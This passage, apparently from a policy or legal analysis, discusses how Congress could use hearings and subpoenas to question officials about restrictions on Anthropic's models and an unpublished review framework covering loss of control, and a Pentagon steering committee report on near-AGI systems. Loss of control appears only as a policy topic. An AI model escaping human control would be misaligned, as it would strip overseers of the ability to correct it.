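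Congress can obtain better evidence through hearings and subpoenas, which WilmerHale expects from the new majority. These could make agency officials explain under oath why they restricted Anthropic's models in June and how their unpublished review framework covers loss of control. The steering committee's report, due on 31 January, should also set out the Pentagon's policy on systems that approach AGI. The law allows the report to have a classified annex, so any views the committee's members have about a supplier that stops may not be made public.
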